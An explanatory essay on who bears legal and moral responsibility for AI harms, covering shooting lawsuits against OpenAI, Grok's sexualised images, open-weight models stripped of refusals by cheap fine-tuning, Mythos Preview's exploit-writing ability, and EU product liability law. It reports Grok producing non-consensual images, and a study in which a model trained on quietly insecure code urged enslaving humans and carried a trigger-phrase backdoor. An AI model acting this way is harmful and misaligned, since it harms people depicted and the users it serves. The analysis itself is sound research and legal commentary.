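In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, Canada. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 after she described scenarios of gun violence. Staff had debated whether to tell the police and decided against it. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not doing so. In December 2026 OpenAI moved to dismiss the resulting lawsuits on the ground that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

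That may be right in law. For attribution, however, the silence was a decided risk, because people at the company had considered the alternative and rejected it. It is still uncertain whether a call to the police eight months before the attack would have prevented it.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times. By its account, she complained about updates made in late 2025 and said she would switch to another model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. This helps OpenAI show that it took precautions and that she had other tools. But it also suggests that a design change can discourage a dangerous user, as the claimants in all these cases have argued.

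The Florida case was still at an early stage by the first week of December 2026, with no known ruling on OpenAI's motion. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor filed a separate federal suit in August. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers the widow's reply to the company's free-speech defence. If a court accepted that defence, it might never have to decide whether the company or the gunman was to blame, since the constitution would protect the chatbot's answers either way. The judge in *Garcia* was "not prepared to hold" at that stage of the case that a chatbot's output was speech.

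### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok produced the images and posted them publicly. Most showed women who had not consented, and some showed children.

Musk at first held users responsible, writing on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. But the British regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X itself on 12 January. The European Commission followed on 26 January, asking whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to its network.

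The people who typed the requests made a choice, and in many places they committed a crime. But the regulators had the stronger argument about the company. In the Florida case, someone would have had to infer a plan from harmless-looking questions, whereas a request to undress a stranger is plainly harmful. Grok also made the harmful thing itself. On 14 January X said that it had blocked such edits of real people for all users, so the company must explain why it did not block them in December.

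Some of the women have brought a proposed class action against xAI. According to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, a federal judge in California refused on 28 September 2026 to pause the case or move it to Texas. The ruling left open whether xAI is liable for what its users asked for.

### "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, states the intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. It therefore decides what counts as misuse, but it can't escape responsibility just by defining that purpose narrowly.

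The term matters most for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or judging creditworthiness. Their providers must estimate the risks of both normal use and foreseeable misuse. They must then remove or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for the risks that remain, and give customers the information they need. A warning or a ban in the terms of use is part of the last step, so it cannot replace the others.

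For example, a provider might sell software that ranks job applications and tell customers that a person must read each one. A busy recruiter will predictably reject the bottom half without reading them. The provider has to plan for that, perhaps by hiding the ranking until the recruiter has opened the applications. It would not have to plan for a recruiter who somehow used the software to forge a passport.

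An ordinary chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk class. The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models concern "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms, so a single death would hardly count, although the preamble recognises that misuse affects these risks. The Act also doesn't compensate anyone. Compensation comes under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Under the directive, a court judges whether a product is defective partly by its reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the preamble, includes the foreseeable behaviour of children. A European family in the Raines' position could use this against a company that blamed a teenager for breaking its rules.

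### When a stranger modifies the model

Every company in these disputes ran its own model, so it could refuse a request, close an account or change a filter. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download gives up those powers. Suppose a stranger downloads a model, trains it further until it no longer refuses anything, and passes it to the criminals who lock the hospital's files. The original developer will say that the stranger's modification was not its decision.

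A developer arguing that it is outside the harm can cite *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a decision of New York's highest court. A young factory worker hurt his hand in a moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. There was evidence that the manufacturer knew about the employer's practice, but the court still found for the manufacturer. It reasoned that a maker need not design a machine whose safety features are impossible to bypass, and that foreseeability does not matter when someone bypasses them deliberately. A model's trained refusals are also a safety feature, and the user has deliberately removed them.

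The *Garcia* test also seems to favour the developer, since the duty there applied only to a defendant that could control the risk, and the developer can't control it once the weights are public. The developer may add that the criminals could have used another open model of similar capability.

The argument that the developer shares responsibility begins with how little it costs to modify a model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed nearly all the refusals from one of Meta's open models with a single graphics processor and less than $200. Developers know that such modifications are possible. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious outsider might achieve. That was a sensible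 precaution, but a company that has tested a modification itself cannot call it unforeseeable.

A developer that cannot withdraw its model after publication chose to give up that control. It had complete control until then, and it knew that publishing was irreversible. If losing control excused the developer, the least cautious way to release a model would carry the least responsibility.

The court that decided *Robinson* later limited it in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a teenager who lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed its guard. The court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of running a machine without its guard. A warning would not protect the hospital, though, because the person reading it would be the one planning the attack. The factory cases are also an imperfect guide because an employer who cuts a hole in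 a gate endangers the people at one machine, while anyone can copy an altered model and send it around the world.

EU rules divide responsibility according to how much someone has modified the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models suggest treating someone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A $200 modification falls far below that threshold, so the original developer remains the only provider with duties under the AI Act. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer.

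The developer's strongest point is about what it could have done other than keep the model private. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested one option, filtering text about biological threats out of the training data. The resulting model resisted attempts to teach it the subject with as many as 300 million tokens of further text. The protection was incomplete, because the model could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt. But the result means a developer can choose safeguards that are harder to remove than trained refusals.

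The fairest way to assign responsibility is probably to look at what the user had to add to the model. If the dangerous skill was already in the published model and the user only unlocked it, the harm is a decided risk of the release, and the developer should have to show that the release was reasonable despite it. The developer's best evidence would be that equally capable models were already public. If the user supplied the dangerous knowledge, through expensive training on material the developer had deliberately left out, most of the responsibility belongs to the user.

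## Did the dangerous capability simply emerge?

Even when a model already had a dangerous skill, its developer may say it never set out to create that skill. Anthropic made such a statement on 7 April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of the Mythos 5 model that took part in the summer's break-ins. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and said they had "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

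The capabilities were finding unknown flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of a computer. In one test, Anthropic measured how often its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

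Carlini and colleagues say the capability "emerged", but they do not claim that nobody could have prevented it. Anthropic's other documents record several decisions that affected how well its models could hack.

### Four meanings of "emerged"

People who say that an ability emerged may mean any of these things:

- it appeared abruptly as models got bigger
- the developer had not trained the model for it
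- nobody predicted it
- nobody chose it

Only the last of these would place the ability outside the developer's decisions, and the others do not imply it. Water in a kettle boils abruptly, but somebody decided to switch the kettle on. A company that sells hay fever tablets does not aim to make drivers sleepy, but it decides to sell the tablets knowing that they do. The firms that first put chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators also chose to use them, although they did not know the chemicals would damage the ozone layer.

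Like any decided risk, an ability is chosen if someone had another option that would probably have prevented or weakened it. This is true even if nobody wanted the ability and the choice was reasonable.

Six months before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) described emergent abilities as skills that smaller models did not show and that were "not necessarily an explicit target of model training". This definition leaves open whether anyone predicted or chose the skills.

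### Abrupt gains and how testers score them

The research debate began with abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if large models have it and smaller ones do not. They adapted the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and then did far better than chance. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of such cases and concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

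In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from how researchers chose to score the models. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so a model can improve steadily for a long time before its score rises.

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and the model has the same chance of getting each step right, whatever happened before. Its chance of completing the attack is then its chance of getting one step right, raised to the 20th power.

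| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 1% |
| 90% | about 12% |
| 95% | about 36% |
| 99% | about 82% |

A tester who counts only completed attacks would see almost no successes when the model gets 80 per cent of steps right, and a highly capable hacker at 99 per cent. Counting correct steps would show steady improvement and give the tester some warning. In real attacks, an agent can notice a mistake and try another route, but the same apparent jump occurs whenever success depends on a long chain of steps.

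Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the jump became a gradual rise. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that two strict scoring methods accounted for more than 92 per cent of the reported cases of emergence. They also made image models appear to gain sudden abilities by choosing a strict enough one. In an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

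The scoring argument does not rule out all abrupt gains. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six tasks the models' predictions of the right answer improved while their test scores stayed flat. But they objected that some jumps also occur on tests where the model only picks a category, so there are no intermediate steps to give credit for. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a direct check on two sets of multiple-choice questions, replacing the right-or-wrong score with the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and with the Brier score, which measures how far all its probabilities were from the truth. Both measures still improved sharply once the model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the scoring argument fully dispelled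 the idea of emergence.

All-or-nothing scoring is the right choice for some purposes. A hospital loses nothing if an attacker completes 19 steps of an attack but fails at the last one, so for the hospital the ability arrives suddenly. But the developer needs to know how close the model is to succeeding before any attack works.

The number of attempts matters too. At 80 per cent per step, a single attempt succeeds about 1 per cent of the time, but an attacker who can try 100 times has roughly a 69 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic saw a similar effect in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model reproduced 28.9 per cent of the known flaws in a public test when spending was limited to $2 per flaw, and 66.7 per cent when it had 30 attempts at each, at a total cost of about $45 per flaw. A developer that tests once on a small budget may therefore honestly report that an ability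 is weak, while a criminal who keeps trying may succeed with the same model.

Some of Mythos Preview's jump probably has the same explanation. Anthropic also scores its models by the worst crash they can cause at each of about 7,000 points in open-source software, on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and took complete control ten times. The easy results more than doubled and the hardest appeared for the first time, much as we would expect from the arithmetic.

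### Can anyone forecast a particular ability?

Developers can quite accurately forecast a larger model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text. They train a series of small models, plot the error against the computing power used, and extend the curve. But the larger model's performance on the particular tasks that customers and criminals care about is much harder to forecast.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes both a success and a failure in predicting what the model could do. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. On a test of judgment, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

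GPT-3 had earlier done no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI suspected that the model's design was to blame. According to Wei and colleagues, Google later solved the problem by training a much larger model, without the design change OpenAI had suggested.

More recent work suggests that such failures are common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task results closely followed a straight line, after a suitable mathematical transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small models can reveal about large ones, describes a similarly mixed record. Better scoring makes the results less irregular but does not solve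 the problem.

One reason a model's capabilities are hard to predict is that its score on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues explained this in a 2024 paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A larger model might give the right answer a probability of 40 per cent, up from 30, and still get the question wrong because another option has risen to 45. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong answer as well as the right one.

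Forecasting works better when researchers know what to look for inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies the induction head, a small mechanism that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The researchers used a simpler precursor to forecast when the full mechanism would appear in each training run. To measure false alarms, they also ran training that could not produce the mechanism. The forecast raised no false alarms in ten such runs on simple artificial languages, but it raised one in all ten runs on a language designed to make the precursor useful for its own sake. A combined signal avoided false alarms in both settings, and its predicted times correlated perfectly with the actual ones. This method depends on knowing in advance which mechanism to watch, and no comparable early sign is known for writing exploits, which draws on many skills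 at once.

A cruder method is to extend the trend in successive models' results. The AI Security Institute, which has tracked hacking skills since 2023, described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field "where cyber performance was already rapidly improving". In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of exploit writing, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

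Anyone who extended that trend would have expected a model this good at exploits in about November 2026, but one arrived in April. That is a serious error for a company that planned to have its safeguards ready by the autumn. But the error is about timing, so it gives little support to the idea that the capability simply emerged.

The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose far above their 2025 level after Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, so some of the rise may reflect a more expensive search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that several AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

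### Which choices change a model's abilities

Size alone does not determine what a model can do. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a Google model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two older models, with 137 billion and 175 billion, did not. They suggested that better training data, including more code and more languages, might explain the difference, but the models also differed in design, and testing each change separately was too expensive.

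*Deep Ignorance* tested the effect of data more directly. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only how they filtered text about biological threats from the training data. They used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that might concern biological weapons, then a small AI model to select which of these to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the dangerous material and did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They were also more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach them the missing material as models trained on unfiltered text and given safeguards afterwards.

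The experiment shows that a developer can decide whether a model acquires some kinds of dangerous knowledge. But it used models far smaller than a frontier model, and knowledge of hacking is harder to withhold than knowledge of biology. A model can write good software without having read about biological viruses, but it has to know how programs fail. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

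Even so, Anthropic has tried to influence its models' hacking skills in both directions. In October 2025 it announced that it had assigned researchers to make Claude better at finding and repairing flaws, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the result. The researchers deliberately avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as "advanced exploitation or writing malware". In April 2026, about a week after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities. The announcement gives no figure for how well this worked, but Anthropic would not have tried it if it thought the ability was beyond its control.

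Given the October work, the April statement that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these capabilities is convincing for exploits, which the researchers had been told to avoid. It is less convincing for finding flaws, unless Anthropic dropped the earlier training when it built the new model.

Laboratories also train models in the skills that make up hacking. *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* (2026), a commentary on the Hugging Face attack, quotes a job advertisement in which OpenAI describes its aim as "persistent, proactive intelligence that can operate computers" and work with other agents. Laboratories train for these qualities because a programming agent that gives up early is not much use. The qualities Anthropic names, "code, reasoning, and autonomy", are similar. Carlini and colleagues call exploit writing a "mostly mechanical process" of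 joining well-understood parts, and say nobody should be surprised that models are getting better at it. A company that trains models in these skills should expect some hacking ability to result, even if it can't predict when.

Finally, choices made after the main training greatly affect what a model can do. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), recent studies find that later training often brings out abilities already latent in a model. As a result, models trained with similar computing power can perform very differently.

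### Narrow training with broad effects

Some effects of training surprise even the people who chose the data. The best-known example, reported by Jan Betley and colleagues in *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), concerns a model's behaviour rather than its abilities.

The researchers took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model ordinary open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions that they had selected, it gave disturbing answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model never did this. On a broader set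 of questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

A model that the team trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did one trained on the same insecure code after the team changed the users' requests to say it was for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the bad behaviour. Apparently the model had learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is helping. In another experiment, the bad behaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, so a test without that phrase would have missed it.

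Before publication, Betley and colleagues asked other safety researchers to rate a list of possible results, and the researchers found the real ones highly surprising. This is about as strong as evidence of unpredictability can be. The team chose to train the model on insecure code, so its later behaviour followed from their decision, but nobody could reasonably blame them for failing to expect remarks about enslaving humanity.

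A developer that got the same result today would be in a different position. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, lists emergent misalignment among the known ways training can go wrong. Anthropic says it checks the training exercises and the data, and would expect to find signs of the problem in one or the other. As a backup, it uses "inoculation prompting", which means telling a model during training that a bad behaviour is acceptable in that exercise, so that it does not learn the behaviour as a general habit. The request for a computer security class had much the same effect in Betley's experiment.

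Anthropic also admits that its checks missed some faulty exercises, which it then used in training. If a later model had developed broad misbehaviour from one of those exercises, the company could say that it had not intended or predicted the result, but not that nobody had known such a result was possible.

### Nobody can list a model's abilities in advance

Even if all this is true, there is still a good argument for the emergence claim. Training produces one model that can attempt almost any task people can put into words, and no laboratory can test it on all of them. Wei and colleagues say that "we likely do not know the full scope" of the tasks such models can perform from a short prompt.

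The list can also grow after training ends. Researchers found that models solved mathematical word problems better when prompted to write out their intermediate steps, but only if the models had more than roughly 100 billion parameters. A developer that tested such a model before anyone knew of the technique would have underrated its ability, however carefully it applied the old methods. Users may also combine a model with tools that did not exist when it was released. It seems unfair to hold a company responsible for an ability that nobody knew how to look for.

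The reply is that the company did not have to know the whole list of capabilities. It decided to train the model, what to test, whether to continue after early results, and who would get access, and it made each decision knowing the general trend. Wei and colleagues were already writing about "emergent risks" in 2022, and named data filtering and forecasting among the possible responses. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that AI had reached an "inflection point" in computer security and that further progress could be quite fast. Mythos Preview followed six months later.

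Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a series of decisions about who could use the model. Early signs in training suggested that it would be very capable. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using it on 24 February. After seeing what the model could do in security tests, Anthropic decided to offer it only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic says its formal safety policy did not require this restriction.

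Anthropic also looked into why its models had started improving faster. It estimates that progress before Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where one divides the trend. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. It keeps the details secret for commercial reasons. So the "general improvements" in the April statement were, at least in part, the work of identifiable people on projects the company had approved.

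Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that partners received in April. Anthropic therefore had a weaker model before the stronger one. An investigator would also want to know what tests of the early version had shown, and who decided to continue rather than stop.

However, "everyone knew that models were improving" is too vague to make a developer answerable for every possible result. If it were enough, nothing a model did could count as a surprise. A developer has less room to say that a capability "emerged" when the warning was more specific. The reply works for hacking because public tests had shown steady progress for years and developers had trained models in the component skills. It would not have worked against Betley and colleagues in early 2025.

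### What remains open to blame

Each meaning of "emerged" excuses something, but in each case other decisions remain.

| If the developer means that the ability | It has a fair excuse for | It may still be to blame for |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared abruptly | Not knowing the exact point at which it would appear | Testing too rarely, allowing too few attempts, or counting only complete successes |
| Was not a training target | Any suggestion that it wanted the ability | Training for the component skills without planning for the combination, or leaving in data that it could cheaply have removed |
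| Was not predicted | Failing to prepare for something that no test or published work had pointed to | Not looking for it, ignoring a known trend, or carrying on unchanged after the first sign |
| Was not chosen | Everything, if no option open to it would have made a difference | Nothing, but the excuse fails if it could have trained, tested or released the model differently |

The word "may" in the right-hand column is important because a decision to train a model that is good at both attack and defence can be sensible. Anthropic has a reasonable case that defenders will gain more than attackers from such models in the long run. Judging the decision requires comparing those benefits with the likely harm and with the drawbacks of the alternatives. It is hard to justify rejecting a data filter that uses less than 1 per cent of the computing power and leaves other abilities intact, but much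 easier to justify rejecting one that removes hacking skills by making the model worse at programming.

On the published evidence, Anthropic's decision about the release of Mythos Preview is the easiest to defend, because the company found the capability before the public did and restricted access to the model. The decisions about training are harder to assess from outside because the relevant research is secret. The excuse that the capability simply emerged is weakest for what a developer does after its own tests have revealed it, because the precautions needed then depend little on how the model acquired it.

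## Who pays for a hazard that nobody could have known?

A developer's decision can cause harm through a hazard that nobody could have discovered beforehand. In a negligence claim, the injured person then bears the loss, because the developer was not careless. European Union product liability law instead requires the maker of a defective product to pay even if it took every care, unless it can prove that the science of the day could not have revealed the defect. Lawyers call this exception the development-risk defence.

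The defence dates from the EU's first product liability law, adopted in 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces that law for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It keeps the defence but counts software as a product, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

### What the developer has to prove

A company that relies on the defence must show that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The EU's Court of Justice explained the older version of this test in 1997, in a case the European Commission brought against the United Kingdom. The company is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what it knew or what its competitors usually did. The court's adviser gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria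 who publishes a finding in Chinese in a local journal. A European manufacturer could fairly say that it had no access to that finding.

Few findings about AI are too obscure for developers to have known about, since most safety research appears online in English. Unpublished findings at a rival laboratory are a harder case. If one developer discovers that a training method makes agents reckless and tells nobody, its competitors can argue that they had no access to the finding. The developer that made the discovery can't use this defence, because it has shown that the defect was discoverable.

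The legal test also does not depend on how much it would have cost to look for the defect, or on whether developers usually do so. A developer that ran a reasonable set of tests and found nothing may have a good answer to a negligence claim, but it has not shown that no available test would have revealed the defect. That is hard for the maker of a frontier model to show if outsiders find the defect soon after release using methods that already existed.

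### How long the developer has to keep looking

Under the 1985 law, liability for a hazard depended on whether people could have discovered it when the product went on sale. Under the new directive, it also depends on whether they could have discovered it while the product was still within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it at any time, so this period lasts until the developer withdraws the model.

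The wording is slightly ambiguous because it refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of control. A developer could argue that the wording lets it choose the release date and ignore anything researchers learned later. That reading would make the added words almost pointless, so a court would probably reject it. Suppose a company releases a model in January, and in June outside researchers publish a test that exposes a dangerous fault. The company might still have the defence for an injury in March but would struggle to use it for one in August.

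A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence if the cause was software under the manufacturer's control, including the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

Judges must also consider the effect of a product's ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features". Most frontier models do not change their own weights during use, but the products built on them may store memories, gain new tools or switch to a newer model. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

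This is hard to reconcile with a defence for undiscoverable defects. If an agent guesses a password, its developer will describe the defect as password guessing, which perhaps nobody had seen before. The injured person will describe it as the lack of any reliable limit on what the agent does, which the developer knew about at release. The defence may succeed if a court accepts the developer's description, but it fails if the court accepts the injured person's. Courts have not yet had to choose, but the preamble supports the injured person's description.

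The position is less clear for a developer that publishes a model's weights. It can publish a corrected version but can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. A court would have to decide whether being able to publish a correction amounts to control. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that gives models away to attract paying customers probably doesn't qualify for the exemption.

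### What the injured person has to prove

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Someone outside the company often could not do this, since even the engineers who trained a model may not know why it behaved as it did. The directive therefore makes proof easier in several ways.

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
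- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose the invoice-matching agent from the earlier example wipes the appointment list of a hospital in Zagreb, and a patient suffers a stroke after the hospital cancels an operation. The patient could ask for the developer's test results and argue that no outsider can trace the agent's conduct to a particular part of its training. If the court presumed a defect, the developer would have to prove that there was no defect or that nobody could have discovered it. The developer could not reduce its payment by blaming the accounting firm that used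 the agent, because the directive does not allow a reduction for a third party's part in the harm.

The hospital itself would get nothing under the directive, because only natural persons can claim. The directive also excludes property used solely for professional purposes and any data used professionally. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, points out that consumers can claim for lost data, so someone whose family photographs an agent deleted would be better placed than a hospital that lost its records. The restriction to natural persons would also have excluded Hugging Face. OpenAI's research model, which accounted for most of the agents in that attack, had also not gone on the market.

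In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law that might have helped organisations, the AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts would have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that autumn. The hospital is left with its own country's ordinary negligence law.

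### Where the new rules apply

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that few had done so.

| Progress by late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
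| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public movement | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some have made progress since. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the governing coalition reported that week that the law had passed (press release, 2026, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Austria is still behind. Its consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and Januschewsky wrote on 4 December that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament (2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

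If a member state is late in putting the directive into national law, injured people there cannot use it to sue a private company, because a directive by itself binds only governments. Models already on the market stay under the 1985 rules at first, but according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Frontier developers change their products often, so this could happen quickly.

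The directive generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than its text, but it lets them remove the development-risk defence. They can keep existing exclusions and introduce new ones for specific categories of product, if the new ones serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. Before introducing a new exclusion, a state must wait up to six months, during which the Commission may give its opinion. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The Netherlands will also keep it, according to the *PLD implementation tracker*, because its government sees no sign that exclusion is desirable.

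The same undiscoverable fault in the same model could therefore lead to compensation in Helsinki but not in Amsterdam. A state could also remove the defence only for frontier models, a fairly narrow category, though Reed Smith's survey mentions no proposal to do this.

### Unknowable hazards in American law

American courts have tried a harsher rule and mostly abandoned it. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's highest court held that asbestos companies could be liable for failing to warn of a danger even if nobody could have known about it when they sold the product. The judges thought that the companies could spread the cost among their customers, and that the threat of liability would encourage safety research. Two years later, in a case about a drug that had discoloured a child's teeth, the same court limited *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case.

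In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), California's Supreme Court allowed an asbestos maker to argue that nobody could have known of the danger. Hawaii's Supreme Court had refused in 1987 to let manufacturers use such evidence, but that is a minority position. Under the third Restatement of Torts, sellers are not liable for unforeseeable hazards, but they are presumed to know whatever reasonable testing would have shown.

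Both systems thus excuse the maker of a product with an unknowable defect, but they treat doubtful cases differently. Under the Restatement, the claimant must prove that the industry knew or should have known of the danger, while the EU requires the company to prove that nobody could have discovered it. If an obscure but published technique would have exposed a model's fault, a European claimant should win, while an American one might well lose. California's AB 316 would not change the American result, because it still lets a developer argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

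### Four nonprofits quote the executives

AI executives have been unusually open about the hazards of their products, and claimants can quote them. On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* collects executives' forecasts. In 2015 Sam Altman predicted that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was about a 25 per cent chance of the future of AI going "really, really badly".

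The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They are not asking for compensation. They rely on a California statute that lets courts stop unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including AI systems improving themselves and the release of systems that break into other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal wrong that covers threats to public health and safety.

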